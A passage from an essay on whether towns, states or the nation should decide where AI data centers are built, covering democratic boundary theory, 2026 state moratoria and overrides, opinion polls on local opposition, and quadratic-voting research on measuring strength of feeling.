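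## The case for letting a wider public decide

When a town decides on a data center alone, it leaves out most of the grid's customers and nearly all AI users. Electricity customers in Ohio, for example, get no share of Virginia's tax on data centers and have no vote in Virginia's counties. People who worry about falling behind China in AI, or about losing their jobs to AI, also have an interest in how many data centers the country builds. On this view, a state or the whole nation should decide, because a larger electorate can include a data center's users as well as its neighbors.

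### Why a vote can't settle who votes

Suppose a township and its county both claim the right to decide on a data center. They could hold a vote on which of them should decide, but first they would have to choose who votes on that. Township voters would probably keep the decision for themselves, while county voters would probably give it to the county. Holding another vote to choose the voters would raise the same problem. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and Dahl complained in the 1970s that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected it. American law mostly relies by default on existing municipal boundaries, which were drawn long before anyone planned a data center.

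Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, sets out three principles that theorists have proposed instead.

- The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whom the decision affects. For a data center, that includes neighbors, customers of the same grid and AI users.
- The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who is subject to the decision. A zoning ordinance binds people who own or use land in the town, and a distant AI user doesn't have to obey it. This mostly favors the town, although the developer has to obey the ordinance and can't vote.
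- The affinity principle gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. That could mean the town or the nation, depending on which ties matter.

### Where Goodin's principle leads

The best-known defense of the all-affected principle is the philosopher Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). Goodin starts from the idea that people should have a vote because they have interests to protect. But who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided. If a county approves a data center, the neighbors lose their quiet, and if it refuses, users lose a little computing capacity. Nobody can know which people will be affected until the vote is over, which is too late to decide who votes. Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and he accepted that this would give nearly everyone in the world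 a vote on nearly everything.

That is also the main objection to it. A woman in Brazil whose questions go to a server in Virginia would get a vote in Loudoun County. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that the principle then can't be used to draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose.

The same paper points out that the principle can also take votes away. A county resident who lives 40 miles from the site, buys power from another utility and never uses AI might lose her vote on the project. And if people have a right to vote because of their interests, it isn't obvious that their votes should be equal, since some have much more at stake than others.

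Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey extended that idea in 2010, arguing that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. This would solve the problem of the woman in Brazil, because her vote would carry almost no weight. If voting power matched stakes exactly and everyone voted for their own interests, the option with the higher total welfare would always win. In the region where a million users would each gain $1 from a site and 1,000 neighbors would each lose $2,000, the neighbors would have twice the users' voting power. But somebody would have to measure those stakes, so widening the electorate doesn't avoid the intensity problem.

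Valentini thinks no single principle for who should decide fits every case, because democracy is justified by other values, such as equality, self-determination and security. That view seems more useful for data centers than a single principle, since a state may be the right body to set electricity rates but not to judge how much noise the residents of a particular street can tolerate.

### The case for overriding a town

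A single refusal costs each AI user very little. The case for an override is much better when every town refuses.

Suppose a state has 100 towns. Each data center causes $1 million in noise and other harms to its host town, and gives every town, including the host, $20,000 worth of better service. A town deciding alone compares $20,000 with $1 million and refuses. All 100 towns do the same, although each data center would have produced $2 million in benefits across the state. If the state instead made every town accept one, each town would bear $1 million in harms and receive $2 million in benefits.

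| | Each host town | Each other town | All 100 towns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every town refuses | No hosts | $0 | $0 |
| Every town hosts one | +$1 million | No other towns | +$100 million |
| Ten towns host ten each | −$8 million | +$2 million | +$100 million |

If every town hosts a data center, every town is better off than if all had been free to refuse. That is a strong argument for letting the state decide, and it doesn't require ignoring the neighbors. In the last row, the total is the same but ten towns suffer badly. The other 90 could cover those losses for about $890,000 each and still gain, so a state that overrides local refusals has a much better case if it spreads the sites among towns or makes the towns that gain compensate those that lose.

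The same argument applies to national security. A town gets only a tiny share of any security benefit from its own data center, so its voters have little reason to consider it. The National Security Institute calls the race to the frontier of AI this century's arms race and says US security will depend on data centers that Americans don't want. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, quoted in the Washington Examiner, says he refuses "to help hand the lead in AI to China." If the country is in danger of losing that lead, it would be strange to let a few hundred voters in each township decide whether data centers get built.

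But this is an argument for having enough computing capacity in the country, and it gives little reason to build on any particular field in Michigan. It also applies much better to some data centers than others, since the same building might run intelligence analysis or generate advertisements. The government has other options for its most urgent needs. Clark and Halsey note that the US Navy has asked companies for bids to put data centers on its bases.

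The wider public also includes people who are afraid of AI. A translator in Chicago who expects AI to take her job has as good a claim to be heard as a programmer who uses it all day. She might also do better in a national debate than a local one, because Congress can regulate AI itself, while a town can only refuse to host a data center.

### The case for leaving the refusal with the town

Defenders of local control reply that distant beneficiaries shouldn't be able to outvote people who bear concentrated harm. In the region with a million users, a vote would approve the site by 1,000 to 1, although the neighbors would lose twice as much as the users would gain. If the neighbors keep a veto, the company has to offer them something.

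Local Progress, a network of local elected officials, makes a version of this argument in *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026). It says localities are "left to manage the consequences while corporations pocket the profits" and urges them to replace quick approvals with rigorous standards.

The principle behind this is sound, but it applies to more than towns. If a state shouldn't outvote a town that bears the harm, then a town that wants the tax revenue shouldn't outvote the one street that hears the fans. A family just over the town boundary may also suffer more than most of the town's voters, yet have no vote. Treating the town as the group that bears the harm is convenient, but in some places it is inaccurate.

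People often seem to prefer whichever level of government they expect to agree with them. Not all opponents of data centers want towns to decide. Liu (2026), in *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con*, argues that underfunded local governments are no match for developers, and Saline Township's experience gives that some support. Some supporters of data centers, on the other hand, have come to favor local control because states have started to reject the projects. KOTA's opinion piece *From New York to Texas, states should respect local control* (2026) compares moratoria on data centers to the decisions of 19th-century towns that turned away the railroads, and warns that communities could lose jobs and tax revenue.

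### New York, Maine and Texas

A wider public may also refuse data centers. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The order pauses state permitting for up to a year for data centers over 50 megawatts that don't already have permits to begin construction, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026). The order exempts hospitals, research centers and educational institutions. The state plans to use the year to study environmental effects and finish rules on how data centers must supply their own power.

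New York's legislature had already passed a one-year pause in June. That bill would cover data centers of 20 megawatts or more and require developers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work, but left open whether she would sign it later.

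Hochul's order overrides only towns that would say yes to a data center. Bruce Blakeman, her Republican opponent in the race for governor, objected that a community that supports a data center should be allowed to pursue one.

In Maine, a concentrated local interest in building stopped a statewide pause on large data centers. In April, Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, which would have paused data centers above 20 megawatts for 18 months, because lawmakers had declined to exempt a redevelopment project in Jay, a town that has struggled since its mill closed. The project was worth $550 million, according to *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a white paper by the law firm McGuireWoods. Mills said she would have signed the bill with the exemption, and the legislature failed to override the veto. She later signed a law that bars data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

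Texas is the country's second-largest data center market, and its leaders had been promoting the state as friendly to the industry. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit data centers waiting to connect to the grid before approving any more. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT's queue held requests for 474 gigawatts from more than 1,800 projects, over five times the grid's record peak demand. Officials later said the audit would cover 250 to 300 projects, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). Projects that bring their own power were exempt, and the state's agriculture commissioner called the directive "all hat and no cattle", according to TechSpot.

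Abbott also had the state's environmental agency pause permit approvals for data centers. The agency had resumed its reviews by November 17, two weeks after he lost his reelection (Foxhall, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). Approvals may soon be paused again, because the winner, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January (Focal News, *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause*, 2026). Texans had many other reasons to vote for or against Abbott, so the result isn't a referendum on data centers. But it should discourage anyone who wants to move these decisions from towns to states to get more data centers built, especially as national polls also show majorities against having one nearby.

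Bills in Congress would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national moratorium in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, but neither has become law.

### Laws that override local refusals

West Virginia has gone furthest in the other direction. Its 2025 law against local limits on data centers cites competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review. MultiState adds that the law diverts most of the revenue from data centers, and that the governor hopes to use some of that money to cut income taxes. This resembles the last row of the table, where a few host communities bear the burdens and the whole state shares the gains. In February 2026, lawmakers rejected efforts to restore local control, according to Mountain State Spotlight's *West Virginians asked for more local control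 over data centers* (2026).

Other states have taken smaller steps, such as making municipalities process applications faster or restricting their grounds for refusal. In Texas, San Marcos became the first city to ban data centers, but Collins (2026) warns in *Zoning authority could be the answer to data center woes* that state legislation might interfere with the ban.

Overrides like West Virginia's will probably stay rare. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that state preemption worked for housing but is unlikely to work for data centers because they are so unpopular. A legislator who forces suburbs to accept apartments can hope for renters' votes across the state, but few voters anywhere are waiting for a data center to open.

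Some states have instead made local refusals stronger. South Dakota rejected a moratorium and passed a law in March 2026 that preserves local authority to regulate, limit or prohibit data centers. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order in August after his own proposal stalled in the legislature (Zimmermann, 2026, *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*). Under the order, the state won't issue its permits for projects above 25 megawatts until the developer has every local approval. McGuireWoods says this effectively gives communities a veto, though Pennsylvania's limits on outright bans still apply.

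No federal measure yet overrides a town's refusal. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, speeds up federal permits and environmental reviews but leaves land use, zoning and utility regulation to the states, as MultiState explains. A second order, in December 2025, called for a draft law to preempt state AI laws. The order exempts state data center laws from that draft, except for "generally applicable permitting reforms", which the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* treats as an opening for preemption. The order also directs agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws, with no exemption for data centers.

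Overcash (2026), in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, argues that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoria and should use them fast. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) told Bloomberg Law that the country would not end up deciding against data centers, because "It's too important". The article mentions fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents, but these suggest that the president would need Congress. The Natural Gas Act lets a pipeline company take land over a town's objections once federal regulators approve the route, and another act of Congress lets those regulators approve some power lines that states have refused. Congress has passed nothing similar for data centers.

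### Do refusals leave users without AI?

The case for letting a wider public override local refusals assumes that those refusals deprive users of something. The dollar value of blocked or delayed projects makes this seem certain. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion in such projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and the estimate for 2025 was $156 billion. In September 2026, McGuireWoods was still citing the $64 billion figure, as if that year's restrictions had caused it.

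These figures measure the planned investment that ran into trouble, not the computing that users lost. Opponents had blocked only about $18 billion of the $64 billion outright and had delayed the rest. A delayed project may still open, and a company that loses one site may build on another. One huge proposal can also dominate a total. A single project at the $50 billion maximum in Clarksville's bond ordinance would make up about a third of the 2025 figure. On the other hand, nobody can count the projects that developers never proposed because they expected a fight.

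Relatively few projects have been canceled. Clark and Halsey cite a Heatmap News count of 25 cancellations in 2025, up from six in 2024. Those 25 are less than 2% of the more than 1,500 data centers in development.

If Clark and Halsey are right that grid connections limit the biggest operators more than local approval does, towns can refuse many data centers without harming users, at least for now. Suppose companies want to build on 100 sites this year, but the grid can connect only 60. If towns refused 20 sites, the remaining 80 would still be more than the grid could connect, and users would lose out only if towns refused more than 40.

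This assumes that the power a refused site would have used can go to another site. That often isn't true, because a site's value may come from being next to a substation with spare capacity. If the grid can serve only 60 particular sites and towns refuse 20 of the 100 at random, the refusals will remove 12 of those 60 on average, leaving 48. The real loss is probably between zero and 12 sites, and it would be larger if residents near good power connections were more likely to object.

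Developers in Texas have asked for several times more electricity than the grid there has ever delivered at once, which suggests that there are plenty of spare data center proposals. Most of those projects couldn't be built soon even if every town welcomed them.

There is little evidence on where rejected projects go, and no count in these disputes tracks them from one site to the next. Besides the expansion of existing campuses, Clark and Halsey point to places with falling property tax revenue, where officials may overlook local opposition. Smaller companies have fewer alternatives, although they can build almost anywhere if their customers don't mind a slight delay in each response. Relocation protects users, but it may just move the noise to a place with less power to refuse, perhaps a county with no zoning. That is a reason for a state to coordinate siting even if users never notice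 a shortage. Dan Panico, the supervisor of Brookhaven, on Long Island, has called for a regional approach while his own town considers an 18-month moratorium.

Refusals have spread to larger areas since Clark and Halsey wrote. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*. The trade publication DCD reported that in September the board of Loudoun County, which depends on data centers for a large part of its budget, voted to pause new applications. Statewide moratoria could matter more to users than town votes, because they leave a company fewer places to build and may stop it from expanding its own campus. New York's moratorium has probably mattered little so far, since companies hadn't been putting the largest data centers there. A long moratorium in Texas or Virginia would be a much better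 test of whether users can do without the sites that residents refuse.

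## Do supporters care more than opponents?

A wider electorate would include more AI users, but that helps a data center's backers only if those users want the center built. Intensity justifies overruling a local majority only if supporters care a great deal and most opponents don't. National polls suggest that most people with strong feelings about data centers oppose them.

### Strong feelings on each side

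Gallup asked American adults in March 2026 about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% were opposed, including 48% strongly opposed, and only 7% were strongly in favor. The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia used nearly the same wording in June and found 45% strongly opposed. In June and July, 44% were strongly opposed when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a question that didn't mention AI (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

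Polls since then have varied more. In August, Heatmap Pro found 61% of registered voters strongly opposed (Common Dreams, *'I've Never Seen This'*, 2026). That same week, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants more data centers built, found only 46% opposed at all (*Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*, 2026). In September, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found 36% strongly opposed (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026). The most recent poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, surveyed likely voters two weeks after the midterms.

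| Poll (2026) | Sample | Strongly opposed | All opposed | All in favor | Strongly in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | 1,330 adults | 31% | 49% | 21% | 7% |
| Gallup, March | Adults | 48% | 71% | 27% | 7% |
| National Security Institute, June | 3,200 adults | 45% | 65% | Under 20% | – |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 adults | 44% | 61% | 14% | 5% |
| Heatmap Pro, August | 2,045 registered voters | 61% | 75% | – | 4% |
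| ITIF, August | 2,007 adults | – | 46% | 26% | – |
| Navigator, September | Adults | 36% | 58% | – | – |
| Rasmussen, November | 1,045 likely voters | 38% | 57% | 35% | 16% |

Opponents are also more likely than supporters to hold their view strongly. In Gallup's poll, about two-thirds of opponents felt strongly, compared with a quarter of supporters. In Rasmussen's poll, the most favorable to data centers, two-thirds of opponents and a little under half of supporters felt strongly.

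These numbers look much more like Dahl's intense majority facing a mild minority than an intense minority facing a mild majority. In a town of 1,000 people with Gallup's percentages, if a strong preference is again worth $400 and a mild one $100, opponents would lose $215,000 and supporters would gain $48,000. For the gains to exceed the losses, each strong supporter would have to gain about $2,800, seven times what a strong opponent loses. A poll can't rule that out, since "strongly" may not mean the same thing to both sides, but showing that supporters gain that much would take other evidence.

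### Why the polls disagree

Gallup and Annenberg both interviewed people in March, but Gallup's total for opposition was 22 points higher. Annenberg let people answer "neither", and 30% did, which explains only part of the gap. If those people had split evenly, Annenberg's total would have been 64%, still below Gallup's. Gallup's figure for strong opposition was also 17 points higher, and a middle option shouldn't attract many people who feel strongly. Gallup's question also mentioned AI, but this probably didn't matter much. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) describes an April survey that asked the question with and without mentioning AI, and the answers about local construction barely changed.

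The gap between the Heatmap and ITIF polls in August is even wider, at 29 points. Heatmap polled registered voters, while ITIF polled all adults. ITIF also asked about a data center as one of ten things a community might build, from housing to wind farms, and data centers still came last.

Polls from late 2025 differ so much that they're hard to use as a baseline. In December, Navigator Research found 36% in favor, 32% opposed and 32% unsure. The same month, Clark and Halsey, at Caltech, found more than 60% opposed, but they had first told all respondents that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and an estimated 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a month. Some respondents also read comparisons, such as 17 Olympic swimming pools, which made little difference. Because everyone saw the basic figures, the experiment can't show how much those figures raised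 opposition.

Polls that repeat the same question are more useful for judging change, and they show views of data centers becoming more negative. Heatmap has asked an identically worded question four times, and opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February, 70% in May and 75% in August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports a rise from 42% to 63% between December and July. Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports the same trend in Pew's much larger survey of 10,548 adults. The share who think data centers are mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% in January to 49% in the summer.

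Views that change this quickly may not be firmly held. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer, and the correlation between their two answers about local data centers was 0.55, where 1 means perfect stability. The correlation for their views on AI's effect on the country was 0.64. Some people who were strongly opposed in July had presumably been neutral in March, and they could change their minds again. But so far nearly all the movement has been toward opposition.

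### Do AI users want data centers nearby?

If heavy AI users were the intense minority, they should at least favor data centers. Clark and Halsey found that high and moderate users were 20% more supportive of a local data center than other people and 20% less likely to oppose one. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found almost no difference in opposition between heavy and light users. It counts people as heavy users if they used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, and as light users if they used it less often.

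| View of new data centers in their area | Nonusers | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed, February–March | 53% | 48% | 48% |
| In favor, February–March | 18% | 19% | 26% |
| Opposed, June–July | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| In favor, June–July | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| Strongly opposed, June–July | 51% | 44% | 41% |
| Strongly in favor, June–July | 5% | 4% | 7% |

Timing explains little of this conflict. If users had gradually adopted the nonusers' view, Annenberg's gap should have been much wider in the spring. It was only slightly wider, because opposition rose by 11 or 12 points in all three groups. Something could have changed between December and February, but it would have had to change quickly.

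Definitions don't explain much either. Clark and Halsey grouped moderate users with high ones, which should have made the gap smaller. In Annenberg's survey, people who had used AI only a few times were as opposed as people who used it constantly.

Wording is a more likely explanation. Clark and Halsey's respondents had just read about millions of gallons of water, which may have alarmed people who rarely use AI more than people who benefit from it. The samples also differed, since Clark and Halsey surveyed registered voters who had volunteered for an online panel, while Annenberg drew a random sample of citizens.

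The two surveys may also conflict less than they seem. If "20% more supportive" means a fifth more, the difference in support is small, because fewer than 15% of Clark and Halsey's respondents supported a data center. If it means 20 percentage points, roughly half the users were opposed and at most about a quarter were in favor. Either way, more users opposed a local data center than supported one.

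Annenberg's table suggests that users feel a little less strongly. Heavy users were 10 points less likely than nonusers to be strongly opposed, although that is about the sampling error for groups this small. Even among heavy users, strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by about six to one.

### Why supporters support them

People who want a data center mostly want it for economic reasons rather than because they want to use AI. In April, Gallup asked them to explain their view in their own words. Two-thirds mentioned economic benefits, including 55% who mentioned jobs. Smaller shares mentioned what AI could do for technology or for them personally. In the National Security Institute's June survey, the words supporters used most were "jobs", "community" and "future".

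Researchers have studied supporters much less than opponents. In July, the National Security Institute, which calls opposition "exceedingly well-mapped", surveyed 1,991 adults to learn who wants data centers. The reasons supporters give suggest that many of them could lose interest if they learned how few permanent jobs a typical site provides, though an electrician who expects two years of construction work would not.

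So a person can want either AI services or a data center without wanting the other. Polls used to show this distinction clearly. In March 2025, Change Research found that 65% of voters supported building data centers across the country, 51% in their own area, and 37% on land near their home. Many people wanted the facilities somewhere else. By April 2026, support had fallen to about 36% nationally, 25% locally and 17% near home. In October, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

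### How many heavy users there are

Surveys differ on how often people use AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 16% of adults had used it almost every day in the past month and another 18% had used it many times, so about a third counted as heavy users. Boudreau reports that 19% use it several times a day and 55% at least once a week. (The summary at the top of her article has a majority using it at least once a day, but the detailed results have once a week.) Clark and Halsey found that more than half of registered voters rarely used AI or had never heard of it.

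It's odd that more people reported using AI several times a day than almost every day, since several times a day is the stricter standard. Part of the explanation may be that some people count reading the summary above their search results as using AI, while others count only chatbots. Annenberg's share of near-daily users also fell from 22% to 16% in four months, even though it interviewed mostly the same people and AI was spreading quickly. That looks more like noise in how people describe their habits than a real decline.

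Perhaps a sixth to a quarter of American adults use AI daily or almost daily, but this large minority doesn't agree about data centers. Under Annenberg's broader definition of heavy use, about 2% of adults are heavy users who strongly support a local data center, while about 14% are heavy users who strongly oppose one.

### What AI is worth to the people who use it

Users might still have a lot at stake without realizing that it depends on data centers. *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, estimates how much generative AI is worth to its users. In an online experiment, people chose between keeping generative AI tools for a month and giving them up for a sum of money. On average, users needed about $98 to give them up. With 82 million American users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024.

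This measures willingness to accept, which tends to produce higher figures than asking what people would pay. It also leaves out what AI is worth to employers. The tools have improved greatly since 2024 and more people use them, so the total is probably higher now.

That value is for the whole service, but a zoning board decides on one building. On the very generous assumption that all of the value comes in equal shares from the more than 1,500 data centers now in development, one site would be worth 78 cents a year to the average user. The real figure should be lower, because existing data centers already keep the service running and a company that loses one site can often use another.

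Seventy-eight cents a year for each of 82 million users adds up to $64 million, so their total stake in a site could be substantial. That total reflects the number of users, though, rather than how strongly each one cares.

People aren't especially warm toward AI itself either. ABC News reports that 50% of Americans think AI is good for them personally and 49% think it's bad for them, but 15% call it extremely bad and only 3% call it extremely good. This doesn't contradict the $98, because a paralegal may find a chatbot very useful and also expect to lose her job because of it.

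### Opposing the building or the industry

Some opponents may also be reacting to AI as a whole, as the National Security Institute's researchers concluded from their comparison with other facilities. ITIF's poll gives this some support. People favored building more data centers in America for online banking and video streaming by 42% to 24%, but opposed building more for training AI models by 33% to 31%. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a presentation by the firm that ran the poll, adds that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed.

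Other evidence points to ordinary local worries, as Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* concludes. Half of the opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and concerns about AI came up much less often. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. So a growing dislike of AI can't explain that rise. Dislike of AI may have contributed over a longer period, because Boudreau reports that favorable views of AI fell from 49% in December to 42% in September, while unfavorable views rose from 41% to 51%.

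Change Research's finding that mentioning AI made little difference seems to be evidence against the institute's view too, but people may already think of AI when they hear "data center". ITIF's question gave respondents something else to think of. Both motives are probably common, and the same person can easily have both.

It matters which motive is stronger, because a siting decision affects the two kinds of opponents differently, even if a poll counts them the same way. A family whose well might run dry has a lot to lose from one particular site. A man who strongly opposes the site because he fears AI will take his job gains almost nothing if the town rejects it, since the company will train the same model somewhere else. His stake in the site is as small as a distant user's. Some of the 48% in Gallup's poll must be like him, so that figure shouldn't be read as the share of Americans who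 would suffer badly from a data center nearby.

Most opponents are also imagining the effects of data centers rather than living with them, though that doesn't make them wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that only 8% of Americans know they live near a data center, and another 15% think they might. The Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative* found in January that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, against 42% of people who had heard a little. People who have heard a lot may have heard mostly from campaigners, but if opposition came only from unfamiliarity, we would not expect them to be the more negative group.

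### What people do about it

Naming an issue as a priority is slightly harder than telling a pollster "strongly oppose", because it means leaving other issues out. In Boudreau's results, 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December, while 60% named inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 38% health care. Even if all of the 16% were strong opponents of a local data center, more than half of the strong opponents would have left AI off their list. That suggests many of them don't feel as strongly as they say. But some may have counted data centers as a cost-of-living issue, since higher energy use and utility bills were the most common worry in the same poll. Others may not see a zoning dispute as a job for Congress.

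Opponents turn up more than supporters. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, reports that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings were negative. If the other 10% were all positive, there were nine negative comments for every positive one. Gallup's poll found about 2.6 opponents per supporter and Annenberg's summer survey found about 4.2, so opponents seem to have been two to three and a half times as likely to comment as supporters. The true difference in how much the two sides care could be smaller, because towns that hold these hearings may be more hostile than the country as a whole, and because hearings on housing also draw mostly opponents, even where most voters favor more of it. Still, the comments are hard to reconcile with a mildly opposed public and a passionate minority in favor.

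There is less evidence on turnout. The recall in Piqua and the ousting of Warrenton's council show that opponents in some towns will vote on this issue, and there is no comparable case of voters removing officials for rejecting a data center. But most of the 2026 measures shared a ballot with contests that would have brought people to the polls anyway. Rasmussen, which polled likely voters, found a smaller gap between the shares of strong opponents and strong supporters than other pollsters did. This could mean that supporters are more reliable voters, but Rasmussen's results also tend to lean Republican, and Republicans are less opposed to data centers.

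Donations are even harder to interpret, because AI companies' donations reflect the profit they expect, and there seems to be no good evidence on whether ordinary users or ordinary opponents give more.

Landowners and developers are the clearest examples of people spending money or effort to support data centers. In Saline Township, they sued within days of losing the vote. A farmer with a buyer for his land may care more about the outcome than anyone else in the township, but a national poll of 1,000 people probably wouldn't include anyone in his position. Polls therefore can't rule out an intense minority in favor of a particular site, but that minority is likely to be the few people who would make money from the site.

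## Can strength of feeling be measured fairly?

The polls that find strong opposition to data centers rely on people's own reports of how strongly they feel. Kendall and Carey doubted the value of such reports. Researchers have since compared them with what people later did, and have tried ballots that require voters to give up something to cast a strong vote. The results are fairly encouraging, but they come from surveys and budget exercises. Nobody seems to have tried such a ballot in a dispute over where to put an unwanted facility.

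### Do people who answer "strongly" act on it?

In October 2018, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to one of three surveys on the same ten issues, including gun control, abortion and the minimum wage (*Who cares?*).

- The ordinary survey asked whether people favored or opposed each policy, and whether they did so a great deal, moderately or a little.
- Another version added a question about how important the issue was to them personally, with five possible answers.
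- The quadratic version gave people 100 credits to spend, at quadratic prices, on votes for or against the ten policies.

The researchers then gave everyone a chance to act on their views by giving up possible winnings. They entered everyone in a lottery with 40 prizes of $100 and asked how much of a prize each person would give to a group for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of the participants came back for more tasks. They could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and the researchers counted the characters they wrote. They could also take money away from another participant after learning that he supported immigration but opposed gun control.

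The ordinary survey question measured strength of feeling reasonably well. People who said they felt strongly about gun control donated more than people who said they felt mildly, so the 48% who told Gallup they were "strongly opposed" probably do care more than other data center opponents. But so many people chose the strongest answer on gun control that the group included both committed donors and people who gave nothing.

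Quadratic voting separated these people better. For gun control, the difference in average donation between the two ends of the scale was about $20 larger with quadratic voting than with the ordinary question, and about $13 larger than with the importance question. The two donation tasks in October together showed a clear advantage over the importance question (p = 0.004), although the difference for immigration alone could have been chance. The later tasks, in a follow-up with fewer than half as many people, showed no clear advantage (p = 0.27), and for letters about the minimum wage all three methods did about equally well.

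This scoring method probably makes quadratic voting look better than it is. Suppose the keenest supporters of gun control give $30 on average. The ordinary survey puts them at the top of its scale, so the predicted donation there is $30. On the quadratic survey, the same people might cast four votes, on a scale that in practice runs to seven. A straight line from zero through $30 at four votes reaches about $52 at seven, although the donations are the same. Cavaillé and her colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the noise in the quadratic answers grew along with the signal.

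People using quadratic voting also had to watch a 90-second video first, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% in the other groups. The money never reached the advocacy groups, because the researchers discovered too late that they couldn't use tax-exempt research funds for political purposes. The winners got their full $100 instead. The participants didn't know this when they chose, so it shouldn't have affected the results.

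Nearly everyone in the ordinary survey strongly supported equal pay for men and women, so the answers showed little about who had a personal stake. In the quadratic survey, people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women. A quadratic survey about a data center might distinguish the family next to the site from people across the county who would also say they strongly oppose it.

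### How the importance question gained ground

The same team was more enthusiastic about quadratic voting in an earlier draft. *Who Cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2022) concluded that asking people how important an issue was to them added little to the ordinary question.

Much of the change seems to come from the scoring. The draft multiplied only the direction of a person's view, +1 or −1, by the importance they gave the issue, from 1 to 5. Two people who called an issue "extremely important" got the same score even if one favored the policy mildly and the other favored it a great deal. The published article multiplied importance by the full answer, from −3 to +3, so these two people scored 5 and 15. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. It is also a fairer test, because a pollster who asks both questions would use both answers.

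The draft also explains why credits might reduce exaggeration. A loyal Republican may claim to care a lot about a border wall because her party does. On an ordinary survey, she can give the strongest answer on every issue. With 100 credits, she has to cut back somewhere, and the researchers assume she will do so where she cares least. This is plausible for party loyalty in an anonymous survey, but people trying to influence a decision may behave differently.

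They advise that the importance question may be enough for issues that are not very politicized. Opposition to data centers still crosses party lines to some extent, so pollsters could learn a fair amount by adding that question to their existing polls.

### What scarcity does to answers

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) had earlier compared the two kinds of survey, with a weaker test of behavior. It used surveys designed by a company, Collective Decision Engines. Of the registered voters who finished, 1,095 answered ordinary questions on ten policies, 1,048 spent 100 credits voting on them, and 1,055 did both.

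Credits made people more selective. Among those who answered both the ordinary and the quadratic questions, 13% gave the strongest possible answer on at least eight of the ten ordinary questions. Only 7% cast three or more votes, which the researchers treated as equivalent to the strongest answer, on that many issues. People also revised about a third of their quadratic answers, but only a twelfth of their ordinary ones. Quarfoot and colleagues read this as a sign of more careful thought, though some of the revisions must have been attempts to fit the votes to the available credits.

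To test behavior, the researchers asked people which issues they wanted more information about in order to take action. Among people strongly in favor of a policy, about 42% asked for information under either method. But the quadratic survey could divide that group further, and those who cast four or more votes were more likely to ask than those who cast three. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, so this is much weaker evidence than a donation.

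People liked the quadratic survey slightly less, rating it 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5. They also seem to have disliked leaving credits unspent. Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on an issue, and the researchers suspect that some used their last credits on questions they had no opinion about. A few hundred such votes could affect the result of a close election.

### Four California propositions

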